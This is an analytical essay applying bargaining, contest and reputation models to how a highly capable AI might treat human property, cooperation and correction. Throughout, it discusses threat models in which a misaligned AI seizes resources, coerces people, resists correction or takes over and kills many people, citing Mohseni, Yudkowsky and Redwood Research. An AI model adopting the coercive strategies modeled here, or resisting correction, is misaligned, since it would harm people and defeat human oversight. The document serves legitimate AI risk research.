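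Staying at peace also takes resources. Skaperdas models two sides that either keep paying for arms every year or fight one decisive war, after which the winner no longer needs arms. An AI that expected to guard against people indefinitely would count the savings from removing them as a gain from war, which would reduce c. If guarding took more resources than fighting, c would be negative and no holdings would be safe from a side that was sure to win. Guarding against people would probably take a very capable AI few resources, but so would fighting them.

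### An AI that still needs people

Everything so far treats people as owners of property and ignores what they produce. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) includes both. In its model, an AI and the human population divide one unit of resources. The AI turns its share into output, meaning progress on whatever it wants. It is fully productive only if people get enough to sustain the labor, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces only a fraction, i, of what it could from the same share, and i measures its independence. At i = 0 the AI can produce nothing without people, and at i = 1 people add nothing to its output.

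Each side has a cost of conflict. People lose some fraction of what they had before AI if bargaining fails. The AI loses c, as a share of the output it would have with all the resources and full human cooperation. (Mohseni writes θ for independence and γ for the AI's cost, and uses p for bargaining power. Here p remains the chance of winning.)

Without a deal, then, the AI gets i − c. If it makes a deal that leaves people a share n, and n is enough to keep them productive, it gets 1 − n. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept the deal only if

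n < 1 − i + c.

Mohseni sets n at the share of resources that would make people as well off as they were before AI existed, which is their no-interaction baseline. People had all the resources then, but they now need a smaller share because AI makes the resources they hold more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI triples that productivity, people need a third of the resources. With c = 0.03, a deal can restore the baseline only if the AI's independence is below about 70 percent. At 90 percent independence, the AI will leave people at most 13 percent of the resources, which gives them about half their pre-AI payoff.

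The similarity to Fearon's condition is no accident. An AI that might lose a war and an AI that would be less productive alone both have a no-deal payoff below 1, and that shortfall is what people can bargain with. One can combine the two models by supposing that the AI wins with probability p and then produces at its independent level. Fighting is worth pi − c, and people can keep up to 1 − pi + c. With p at 0.95, i at 0.9 and c at 0.03, that is 17.5 percent. With full independence and certain victory, Mohseni's condition becomes n < c and Fearon's becomes q ≤ c, which are the same inequality if people hold exactly what they need. (The only difference is whether a tie counts.)

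But people might hold much more than they need. An AI could then seize most of their property and still leave them better off than before AI existed. So an AI could meet Mohseni's condition, which tests human welfare, without respecting boundaries.

Mohseni assumes that c will shrink as AI becomes more capable. Suppose people can destroy a fixed amount of the AI's output, equal to 3 percent of the total today. If the AI becomes a hundred times more productive, the same damage is 0.03 percent of the total. The assumption fails if people's ability to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output, which might happen for a while. An AI with all its data centers on one power grid, for example, could lose the same fraction of its output to a blackout however productive the data centers became. But an AI that expects conflict has an obvious reason to spread its data centers across several grids.

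People can also have enough leverage in principle and still do badly. Mohseni solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters, assuming that the AI doesn't care about people and loses nothing from conflict. In 62 percent of cases, there was a deal that would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but they reached one in only 37 percent. In the cases where such a deal existed but wasn't reached, the AI's bargaining power pushed people below their baseline. (The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.) In one scenario where capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, people fall below the baseline when the AI could produce only about a third of its output alone.

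Two common reassurances do little to change this. Competition between AIs for human partners raises the human share, but only up to 1 − i, because no AI will give up more for cooperation than it gains from it. Comparative advantage implies only that people add something, but they need to add more than it takes to keep them at their old standard of living.

Groups that supply what the AI needs also have to bargain together. If several identical groups can each supply it, they undercut one another until the winning group gets no more than its disagreement payoff. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a bottleneck. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent controls the computing supply chain and stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all. When the AI is 50 percent independent, the rest of the population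 stays above its baseline only if the AI cares about it substantially, although this depends on Mohseni's assumption that these people bargain less well and suffer more from conflict.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and conflict costs it nothing, it leaves people something only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents care as a weight, a, on the human payoff, with the remaining 1 − a on the AI's own output. Let k be the AI's capability, the output it gets from all the resources, and let b be the human payoff at the pre-AI baseline. If the AI leaves people the share n, it gives up kn of its own output and people get b. That is worthwhile to the AI only if ab is greater than (1 − a)kn, so the weight has to satisfy

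a > kn / (kn + b).

This bound holds under any bargaining rule if people get diminishing returns from resources. If k is 100 and n is one third, b is 0.63 in Mohseni's formula. The AI then gives up 33 units of its output to provide 0.63 units of human payoff, so it needs a weight of at least 0.98. If k rises to 1,000, the minimum weight is 0.998.

The weight of 0.98 depends on the units for the two payoffs, as Mohseni acknowledges, so it doesn't necessarily mean near-perfect devotion to humanity. How the required weight changes is more informative. It approaches 1 if the value the AI gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to what people get from them, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. If that premise is false, the weight stays bounded away from 1. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination of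 parameters required a weight of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 percent in the original calculations.

Growth could also lower the requirement by reducing the resources needed to satisfy people. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, n falls as k rises and the bound doesn't change. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets.

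Care for people is also hard to maintain in a population of AIs, because the AIs that give resources to people keep fewer for themselves. Mohseni supposes that AI variants grow in proportion to what they keep. If caring variants leave people 10 percent, an uncaring variant spreads unless sanctions take at least 10 percent of its resources on average. Monitors who catch 30 percent of uncaring variants and confiscate half their resources take 15 percent on average, which is enough. If they catch only 15 percent, the average loss is 7.5 percent and the uncaring variants take over.

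### Whether people are cheap to spare

The writer Matthew Barnett takes a more hopeful view of an AI that no longer needs people. As Mohseni reports the argument, such an AI also has less reason to harm them, and an AI with a bounded goal could satisfy people using few of its resources if they wanted only consumption. For example, an AI that wants to keep a power grid running, and already has everything it needs to do so, would gain almost nothing by taking a farm.

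Fearon's model supports this, because c measures the cost of conflict relative to the possible gains. Fearon notes that if two states see little to gain from beating each other, c is large even when neither expects much damage. For an AI with a satiable goal and ample resources, the farm is worth almost nothing, so even a slight cost is enough to deter it from taking the farm. This argument holds only if the goal is satiable in every respect. An AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of keeping the grid running might see people as a threat, and would then have something to gain by disarming them.

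Mohseni accepts that Barnett's argument holds for people who care only about consumption, but points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI. Even an AI with a bounded goal has a reason to resist correction, and the more effective the correction is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. People would be worse off without the ability to correct the AI, but a boundary-based default wouldn't protect that ability, because it reaches inside the AI's own boundary.

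Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argues that people can't count on a superintelligence sparing them just because it would lose little by doing so. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he won't give you $77. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that doesn't care about the result has no reason to give up even a small amount. He also doesn't expect people to get the sunlight through trade, since a superintelligence could probably produce more with it than people could offer in exchange.

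The argument requires at least some AIs to have goals that always benefit from more resources, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. Companies want AIs that work hard on difficult problems, and if one built an AI that was content with a small solar panel in the woods, it would consider that a failure and build another. An AI with many goals would always benefit from more resources if it could always advance even one of them a little further by using more energy. And a lazy AI might find that the easiest option was to build a hardworking AI to do its work. These reasons seem fairly good as an account of what happens across many AIs over a long time, but weaker as a prediction about any particular AI.

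The Arnault analogy is about giving, whereas a boundary-based default only requires not taking. Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, but he doesn't steal $77 from them either, presumably because he would lose far more if he were caught. A superintelligence might face no such penalty, and then the small size of the sum wouldn't protect anyone. Sunlight poses a different problem because, like the stream that Bill drains before it reaches Jack, it lies outside anyone's boundary. An AI could block it and let people freeze without crossing a boundary.

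Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive, such as slight concern for people or a possible reward from other powerful beings, could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI that had taken over would have some such motive. A commenter on the notes put this at no more than 10 to 15 percent, partly because training that instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover.

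Most of the difference between this and Mohseni's required weight of 0.98 comes from how much the AI has to provide. Mohseni's numerical case requires a third of all resources, enough to restore people's former standard of living. If a billionth is enough, and k and b stay the same, the required weight falls to about one in six million. But it rises again as k grows, so with an insatiable goal a fixed amount of care eventually becomes too little. An AI that cares a millionth as much about people as about its own goal will spend nothing on them, rather than a millionth of its resources, if every unit of resources is more valuable to it elsewhere.

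Redwood Research lists other cases in which slight care would fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay, and AIs racing one another might be unable to wait that long. Slight care also wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to win in the first place. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects an outcome closer to either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of waiting for industry to destroy them.

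Keeping people alive is also a much weaker condition than respecting their boundaries. According to the notes, an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone alive in a shelter. In Nesov's farmer example, this would be like taking the farm and the house and sparing only the farmer's body. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth as well would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but it would take more than the shelter would, and an AI that cared just enough to provide the shelter would stop there.

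## When both sides gain from a rule that ignores threats

The losses from conflict described in the last section occur only if the two sides fight. But a side that wants its threats to influence the talks has to pay for the means to carry them out before the talks begin, and it doesn't get that money back if the talks succeed. Even the stronger side might therefore prefer a rule that ignores threats, since neither side would then need to arm to get a better deal.

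### Arming for the bargaining table

Economists study this problem with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it spends relative to the other. The models apply to lawsuits as well as wars, with legal fees in place of weapons. In Skaperdas's version, two equally strong sides dispute a resource worth T. They first choose the amounts they will spend on arms, eA and eB, and no court can enforce an agreement to spend less. Then they divide the resource peacefully. If they fought instead, side A would win with probability eA/(eA + eB).

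Let w be the weight that the division gives to threats. (Both w and k have new meanings in this section.) A's share of the resource is

w·eA/(eA + eB) + (1 − w)/2.

If w is 1, each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning a fight. If w is 0, they split the resource evenly however well armed they are.

Each side keeps arming until one more dollar of arms brings in only one more dollar of the resource. For A, this happens when wT·eB/(eA + eB)² = 1. The sides are alike, so they spend the same amount, wT/4 each. Each side gets half the resource and nets T/2 − wT/4, or (2 − w)T/4.

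Suppose T is $100. If w is 1, each side spends $25 on arms to get the same $50 it would get if neither armed. If w is 0, each side keeps the full $50, so both do best under the rule that ignores threats. They can't get the same result through individual restraint while w is above 0, because a side facing an unarmed opponent gains by buying a few weapons.

Standard bargaining theory doesn't set w, the weight given to threats, to 0. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resource, the Nash solution gives threats a weight of 0.8, so each side spends $20 on them and nets $30. Nash's 1953 model has no such waste because threats cost nothing in it.

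Skaperdas concludes that norms matter economically even where no authority stands above the parties, because any given balance of power allows many different settlements. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012) argue in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* that societies with potentially hostile relations can end up spending a lot or a little on arms, depending on their institutions and on how they expect to settle disputes.

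### Which division rules encourage the least arming

A rule may take threats into account without rewarding them much. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three such rules. In its model, two sides dispute some land, and each can use its labor to farm or to make guns. Extra land adds less and less to a side's output. A side's threat payoff is what it would expect from fighting with the guns it has, and its ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other side no worse off than in a fight.

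- Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice leaves both sides the same distance below their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves both sides the same fraction of the way from their threat payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

When the two sides start with equal land and labor, they make the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the disputed land under every rule, so both are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

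Under split-the-surplus, a new gun directly raises its owner's claim, while the lost farm labor shrinks a surplus that both sides share. Under equal sacrifice, the lost labor lowers the owner's own ideal payoff, and the gun helps its owner only by slightly lowering the opponent's ideal payoff. The reduction is small because the opponent holds most of the land in its ideal outcome, so giving up a little more barely affects its payoff.

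This advantage depends on diminishing returns. When the sides can transfer payoffs one for one, the three rules give the same result. In the earlier example, a joint project is worth 12, and seizure against resistance would give the AI 7 and the humans nothing. The AI's ideal payoff is 12 and the humans' is 5. The Nash deal gives the AI 9.5 and the humans 2.5, leaving each side 2.5 short of its ideal, so it is also the equal-sacrifice deal.

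Anbarci and colleagues suggest that their result explains why governments condemn threats yet keep buying weapons. The condemnations could help maintain a norm that gives threats less weight and so makes weapons less worth buying, even though condemning threats while arming may look hypocritical.

The ranking is less reliable when the sides differ in resources or technology. In numerical simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, equal sacrifice remained best for both sides when these differences were moderate, but when they were large, there was sometimes no rule that both sides preferred.

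### When one side's arms are better

Two equal sides are the easiest case for a norm against threats, and a dominant AI is probably the hardest. The following extension of Skaperdas's model to unequal sides is this reference's own calculation. Let side A's arms be k times as effective as B's, so that A wins a fight with probability k·eA/(k·eA + eB). The rule that ignores threats is now the boundary-based default, which gives B the share q. A's share is

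w·k·eA/(k·eA + eB) + (1 − w)(1 − q).

A stops arming when wTk·eB/(k·eA + eB)² = 1, and B stops when wTk·eA/(k·eA + eB)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if eA = eB, so each side spends wTk/(1 + k)². A's chance of winning is then k/(1 + k). After paying for its arms, A nets the following fraction of T:

w·k²/(1 + k)² + (1 − w)(1 − q).

This is a weighted average of what A would get if only threats counted and what it would get under the default. A therefore prefers the default if 1 − q is at least k²/(1 + k)². When people hold half of what is at stake, the AI prefers the default only if its arms are less than about 2.4 times as effective as theirs. The cut-off rises to about 18.5 times when people hold a tenth, and about 198 times when they hold a hundredth.

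The table shows the outcome when only threats count (w = 1), with all amounts as percentages of T. The last column gives the most the weaker side can hold before the stronger side would rather have threats count.

| k | Stronger side's chance of winning | Arms spending, each side | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets | Largest q the stronger side accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
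| 3 | 75% | 18.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3% | 82.6% | 0.8% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The stronger side gains from ignoring threats because it saves on arms, but this saving almost disappears as that side becomes dominant. If the stronger side wins with probability p, each side spends p(1 − p) on arms, and the stronger side accepts the default if the weaker side's share, q, is at most (1 − p) + p(1 − p). This is Fearon's condition from the last section, with the cost of arms in place of the cost of fighting. At p = 0.95, the weaker side can safely hold 9.75 percent instead of 5 percent. The saving can raise the weaker side's safe share to nearly twice its chance of winning, but no higher, so it helps little when that chance is close to zero.

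Some division that ignores threats is always better for both sides than arming. When the stronger side is ten times as effective at fighting (k = 10), both sides gain if the weaker side gets any fixed share between 0.8 and 17.4 percent. But boundaries don't move when the balance of power changes. If people own 60 percent of the world when an AI becomes ten times as effective at fighting as they are, the AI might well agree to a rule against threats, but not one that starts from existing property.

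The AI's preference also depends on whether it has already paid for its arms. Suppose k is 10 and people hold 15 percent. Before it arms, the AI prefers the default, which gives it 85 percent, to the 82.6 percent it would have left after paying for arms. Once it has paid, it would rather have threats count, because its strength would now bring it 90.9 percent. An AI that needed the same arms anyway to deal with rival AIs would prefer this from the start.

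Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, also find that sides who expect to bargain invest most when they are equally strong. But in their model a much stronger side may prefer to commit to fighting. Fighting strength depends on an advance investment and on further effort made only if there is a fight. Suppose the stronger side's efforts are three times as effective, both sides face the same costs, and strength rises with the square root of the advance investment. By the model's formulas, if the two sides expect to bargain, each invests 9.4 percent of the prize, and the stronger side gets 75 percent and nets 66 percent. If they expect to fight, the weaker side invests only 0.9 percent, because it will probably lose and would have to spend more during the fight. The stronger side then has a 90 percent chance of winning and nets 73 percent on average,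 while the weaker side's payoff drops from 16 percent to 0.1 percent.

The fight in this example destroys nothing, so a real war would be less tempting. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of rules that favor the weak. Schaller and Skaperdas also consider a version in which the weaker side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and captures the whole gain from avoiding a fight. The stronger side then almost always prefers conflict. Under a rule that ignored threats completely, the stronger side would at least save what it would have spent on arms, but as the table shows, a very strong side doesn't save much.

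### What trade adds

The prospect of trade can make a rule against threats easier to keep. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, two equal countries use a disputed resource to make different goods, which they can trade only if they settle. If the goods are different enough, neither country wants the whole resource, because it would then have nobody to trade with. This holds when the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good can replace the other, is below 2. At 2, half the resource with trade is worth exactly as much as all of it without trade.

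At or below the turning point, a country's ideal payoff no longer depends on threats when the two countries are equally armed, and equal sacrifice leads to no arming. In part of this range, split-the-surplus can lead to either no arming or some arming. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. Above the turning point, the countries arm under all three rules, but least under equal sacrifice.

An AI that could make close substitutes for everything people produce would be far above the turning point. This suggests that trade supports a norm against threats mainly while the AI still needs people. Mohseni's measure of independence captures the same worry.

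If nobody arms, however, a small force is enough to take everything that isn't secure. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, ask when two unarmed sides would both refrain from attacking. The rule they study is close to a boundary-based default, since under peace each side keeps its own output. Suppose none of that output is secure, and a war would leave a fraction s of it intact. A side that secretly arms and attacks gets a fraction s of the combined output, so it stays peaceful only if it already holds at least that much. Both sides can meet this condition only if war destroys at least half of the combined output.

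The poorer side has the motive to attack. That might be reassuring if the AI is already rich, but a newly capable AI could own very little. Suppose people hold 90 percent of the total, the AI holds 10 percent, and war would destroy 60 percent. The AI would attack because it could get the remaining 40 percent. People could secure an unarmed peace by giving the AI 30 percentage points in advance, which is a third of their property. They would still be better off than if both sides armed and fought, which in the model would leave them with only about 19 percent.

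In the same model, trade can keep the peace even when war destroys nothing, but only if at least three-quarters of each side's output is secure to begin with. Peace is also harder to keep in a lasting dispute. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) point out in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* that even trading partners have to renegotiate their settlements under the threat of war, so the saving on arms from one decisive war, described in the last section, is still a reason to fight.

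### The norm that is cheapest to enforce

In all of these models, the parties follow whatever division rule they have. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks instead which rule would be easiest for a society to enforce when people can break it. Two people are making something that will be worth $1, and before they finish, either one can steal it and sell it for $0.60. Without a norm against stealing, each expects the other to steal and tries to steal first, so the work never gets finished. A norm can prevent this if breaking it brings enough punishment or guilt.

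Under an even split, a penalty of 10 cents is enough, because a thief would gain only 10 cents. Under an 80–20 split, the penalty has to be 40 cents to stop the person with the smaller share from stealing. If larger penalties take more resources to maintain, the even split is the norm that takes the fewest. In this case, the power to take things leads to equality only because both people have it.

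Tatur then supposes that stealing costs the second person 5 cents. The cheapest norm now gives the first person 52.5 cents and the second 47.5. The same logic leads to a much more unequal split when the gap in power is large. In another version, each person can try to grab a bigger share, but larger grabs are more likely to fail, and a failed grab ends the cooperation. If an AI's attempts were a tenth as likely to fail as a human's, and both cared only about expected amounts, the cheapest norm would give the AI 91 percent.

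Suppose, finally, that only the AI can steal, and that it could sell the unfinished good for 95 cents. A norm that gave it 95 cents would need no enforcement, while an even split would need a penalty of 45 cents. Tatur doesn't address whether or when norms form. The even split would hold only if someone could impose that penalty on the AI, or if the AI cared enough about the norm to give up 45 cents for it.

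## Repeated dealings and reputation

A party that robs its trading partner may lose that partner's business for good, and others who hear about it may refuse to deal with the robber. How much the risk of these losses protects a weak party depends on what the strong one would lose and how long the proceeds of taking would last.

### What continued trade is worth

Suppose an AI gains 1 a year from trading with a group of people. It could instead take everything inside their boundary, which would bring it a single gain of 30 and end the trade. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the value it puts today on a gain of 1 a year from now. Trading forever, starting this year, is worth

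1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.95, the trade is worth 20, so the AI does better by taking. If δ is 0.98, the trade is worth 50 and the AI leaves the boundary alone. The break-even point is about 0.967.

The AI also has to allow for the chance that the trade will end anyway. Suppose δ is 0.98, but each year there is a 4 percent chance that the AI will find a way to do without these people. It should then act as if its discount factor were about 0.94, which makes the trade worth about 17, so it takes the 30 instead. An AI that expects to become independent may therefore stop respecting boundaries while it still needs people.

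The example assumes that the AI gains from taking only once, as it would if it seized a stock of fuel and burned it. But land, mines and data centers produce income every year. If taking them brings the AI y a year forever, it compares y/(1 − δ) from taking with 1/(1 − δ) from not taking. The discount factor cancels out, so the AI takes whenever y is greater than 1, however patient it is.

Patience can even make the AI more likely to attack. Suppose y is 1.5 and conquest has a one-time cost of 15. Conquest adds 0.5 a year to the AI's income, which is worth 10 if δ is 0.95 and 25 if δ is 0.98, so only the more patient AI would stop trading and attack. Patience protects people when the AI wants something from them that it can't get by force, such as willing work, but not when it could run their assets better without them.

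### What repetition makes possible

When the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other's past conduct, which greatly widens the range of stable outcomes. The folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describes that range. If two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its floor, the lowest payoff the other can force on it.

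In the proof for two players, if either breaches the agreed pattern, both spend a fixed number of rounds holding each other to the lowest payoff they can impose, then return to cooperating. Punishing may hurt the punisher too, so the plan must also penalize anyone who fails to punish.

Suppose the AI and the humans can run the joint project worth 12, from the section on threats, every year. If the humans withdraw and resist, the AI can still get 7 by seizing what they have, so its floor is 7. The humans' floor is 0. With enough patience, the AI could end up with anything between 7 and 12, and the humans with anything between 0 and 5, though some outcomes would waste part of the 12. The deal based on boundaries gives the AI 7 and the humans 5, which is the least the AI could get in this range and the most the humans could.

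If the AI couldn't enter the humans' boundary at all, the floors would be 6 and 4, and the humans would get between 4 and 6. The folk theorem doesn't determine which outcome the parties will reach in either case, but a party that others can overrun has a very low floor, and repetition doesn't raise it.

The theorem also assumes that the parties play the same game every year, which favors the weaker side. People who lost their land, factories and weapons in the first year would have nothing left to withhold in the second, so the threat of future punishment would have to come from someone else.

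### Reputation with later partners

An AI that has dealt with one group may later deal with others, who can learn from what happened. Economists first studied this using the example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of many towns. A price war costs the chain more than sharing a market, but a few might scare off later competitors.

Reinhard Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the chain's payoffs and how many towns there are. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight and the competitor enters. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter anyone. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

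Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, so that it passes for one that enjoys it, and competitors who understand this stay out. In one of their examples, competitors who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

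The same logic applies to demands for other people's property. In the section on threats, the humans could ignore the AI's threat when the AI would get only 5 by seizing, less than the 7 from a fair deal. Suppose the AI meets a hundred such groups one after another and demands 8.5 from each. A group that gives in gets 3.5. A group that refuses gets 5 if the AI backs down and nothing if it seizes, so refusing makes sense only if the AI is at least 70 percent likely to back down.

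Suppose the groups think there is one chance in a thousand that the AI always carries out its threats. If a group refuses because it thinks the AI has at most a 30 percent chance of seizing, and the AI does seize, that one-in-a-thousand probability more than triples. Five such seizures would raise it above 40 percent, and after that no group could think the AI had a 70 percent chance of backing down. An ordinary AI would lose 2 on each of the five seizures and gain 1.5 from each of the 95 groups that followed. The early groups can work this out, so they give in at once. The AI gets 8.5 from nearly every group, the same as in Nash's model, where its threats are binding by assumption.

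Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion by supposing that competitors are slightly unsure whether the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. As their doubts shrink towards zero, the threat still deters some of them, but the probability of a fight falls to zero. A harsh reputation could therefore produce what looks like peace. They also find that the reputation is worth more when the firm is more patient or has more encounters ahead. In the AI example, if the rounds continue indefinitely, losing 2 now to gain 1.5 in every later round is worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.57.

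So a strong party that cares about its reputation may want to be known as harsh. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, give the general result for a patient player who meets a series of partners, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. If there is some chance, however small, that this player always takes the action it would most like to commit to, then in any equilibrium it does almost as well as if it could make that commitment.

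Which commitment the AI would choose depends on what its partners can do. If traders can stay at home with their goods, an AI known for robbing them gets nothing, so its best commitment is to leave their property alone. If the partners have nowhere to go and the AI can reach everything they own, its best commitment may be to punish anyone who refuses its demands. Patience and good records help the AI build either reputation.

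An AI can build a reputation for restraint quickly. Suppose that every year a new trader decides whether to ship goods, while the AI decides whether to protect whatever arrives, and later traders can see what the AI chose. Each trader ships only if protection seems more likely than not, and the traders start out believing there is a one in a thousand chance that the AI always protects. Every time a trader stays away and the AI protects anyway, that probability at least doubles. It can't double ten times without exceeding 1, so at most nine traders will stay away. Manea (2016) proves the general version of this bound in the lecture slides *Reputation*. With a discount factor of 0.98, the AI would get at least 83 percent of what it would have got if every trader had trusted it from the start.

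However, the traders have to be able to see the AI's policy even when nobody ships goods. Fudenberg and Levine point out that their result needs modifying when the players move in turn, because different strategies may then look the same from outside. If the AI can show restraint only when goods are within its reach, and nobody sends any, it can't show that it would leave them alone. It can demonstrate harshness whenever a group refuses its demands, and if the group gives in, the AI gets what it wanted anyway. An AI that nobody trusts may therefore find a reputation for harshness easier to acquire than one for restraint.

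The weaker side can build a reputation as well. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, one competitor challenges the chain repeatedly, and the chain is unsure whether this competitor prefers fighting to staying out. This leads to a war of attrition in which both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first. People could gain from a reputation for resisting an AI, but only if those who bear the losses from resisting also share in the later benefits. A hundred groups that each meet the AI once would not have this incentive to resist unless they acted together.

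### Stubbornness in a long negotiation

Reputation can also matter within a single long negotiation. Abreu and Pearce study two parties who keep interacting while they bargain and can sign a binding contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it always makes the same demand and treats the other side the same way until it gets what it wants. Ordinary parties choose a stubborn type to imitate, and then each waits for the other to give in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's model with binding threats.

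Suppose the AI demands 9.5 of the 12 units and seizes the humans' property every year until they accept. The humans demand 4 and resist, so the two demands exceed the 12 units by 1.5. The humans get nothing while they wait, so each year of delay loses them the 2.5 the AI is offering. The AI gets 7 while it waits and the humans are offering it 8, so it loses only 1 a year.

The humans will hold out only if they think the AI is quite likely to give in soon, so when it doesn't, they quickly become convinced that it is stubborn. The AI is willing to wait even when the humans are less likely to give in soon, so its belief that they are stubborn grows more slowly. If each side starts out seeing only a tiny chance that the other is stubborn, this difference means that humans who aren't stubborn almost certainly give in at the start.

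Demanding too much doesn't work, though. Suppose the AI demands 11 and the humans demand only 2.5. The demands are again 1.5 too high, but now the humans lose 1 for each year of delay and the AI loses 2.5, so the AI is under pressure to lower its demand. Each side can secure roughly its Nash payoff, 9.5 for the AI and 2.5 for the humans, by demanding that amount.

The AI's success depends on the harm it does during the talks. If it respected the boundary while it waited, the humans would get 4 a year and would have no reason to accept an offer of 2.5. So in this model reputation entrenches coercive power, even without Nash's assumption that the parties can commit to threats.

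The parties do have to be able to commit themselves to deals. If no contract is binding, people who accept an offer can't be sure what they will get, and Abreu and Pearce note that a huge range of outcomes becomes possible again, even when a party might be stubborn. People facing an AI that can break its contracts are therefore no longer predicted to get only 2.5, but they have no assurance of getting even that much.

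The result also depends on which kinds of unusual behavior the parties think are possible. In Abreu and Pearce's model, stubborn parties announce their type at the start, so nobody confuses one type with another. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops this assumption and adds "soft" types, which at first behave just like stubborn ones but may give in at any moment.

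In Wolitzky's example, two players can share a total of 2. If the only unusual type insists on 1, each ordinary player gets 1. Now suppose nine out of ten unusual players are soft. An ordinary player who imitates a stubborn one looks at first like a soft one, so the opponent holds out for a better deal. By the time the opponent is convinced, the imitator has lost 90 percent of the deal's value to delay, and imitation is no longer attractive. An ordinary player can then end up with anything from 0.1 to 1.9, depending on what the two expect of each other. Greater patience doesn't narrow the range, because the wait gets longer in the same proportion.

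Wolitzky proves a similar result for a wide class of games. Applied to the project worth 12, it would again allow almost any efficient deal that gives the AI more than 7 and the humans more than nothing. The result requires soft types to be common relative to stubborn ones, although both can be very rare overall. So people won't necessarily end up with Nash's threat-based deal, but the theory gives them no reason to expect a better one. It would help them if the AI expected its own apparent stubbornness to be temporary and theirs to be permanent, but it isn't obvious how they could bring that about.

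### When victory ends the contest

These models assume that the relationship continues whatever happens, but war can end it. The saving on future arms, mentioned earlier as a reason to fight, grows the more the sides value the future. Skaperdas shows this for two equally strong sides who dispute a yearly income of T. Each year, they buy arms and then either share the income or fight a decisive war, which permanently reduces the income to a fraction s of what it was.

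A war this year would decide who gets all future income, so each side arms to protect its future shares as well as this year's. Each spends sT/(4(1 − δ)) a year. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a war would destroy 90 percent of the income, so s is 0.1. Each side then spends T/2 every year, and together they use up the whole income. Once they have paid for this year's arms, peace is worth only T/2 to each side, its share of this year's income, because arms will use up its share in every later year. War gives each side an even chance of getting a tenth of the income forever, which is worth T, so they fight even though war destroys most of the income.

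In general, the two sides fight if

s/(1 − s) > 2(1 − δ)/δ.

The right-hand side shrinks as δ rises, so more patient parties will fight more destructive wars. The model can also cover unequal parties if one has more effective arms, as in the last section. If the stronger party wins with probability p, the right-hand side becomes (1 − δ)/(2δp(1 − p)). The table shows how much of the yearly income a war could destroy before both parties would prefer peace.

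| Stronger side's chance of winning | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 9% | 64% | 82% |
| 99% | 2% | 27% | 49% |

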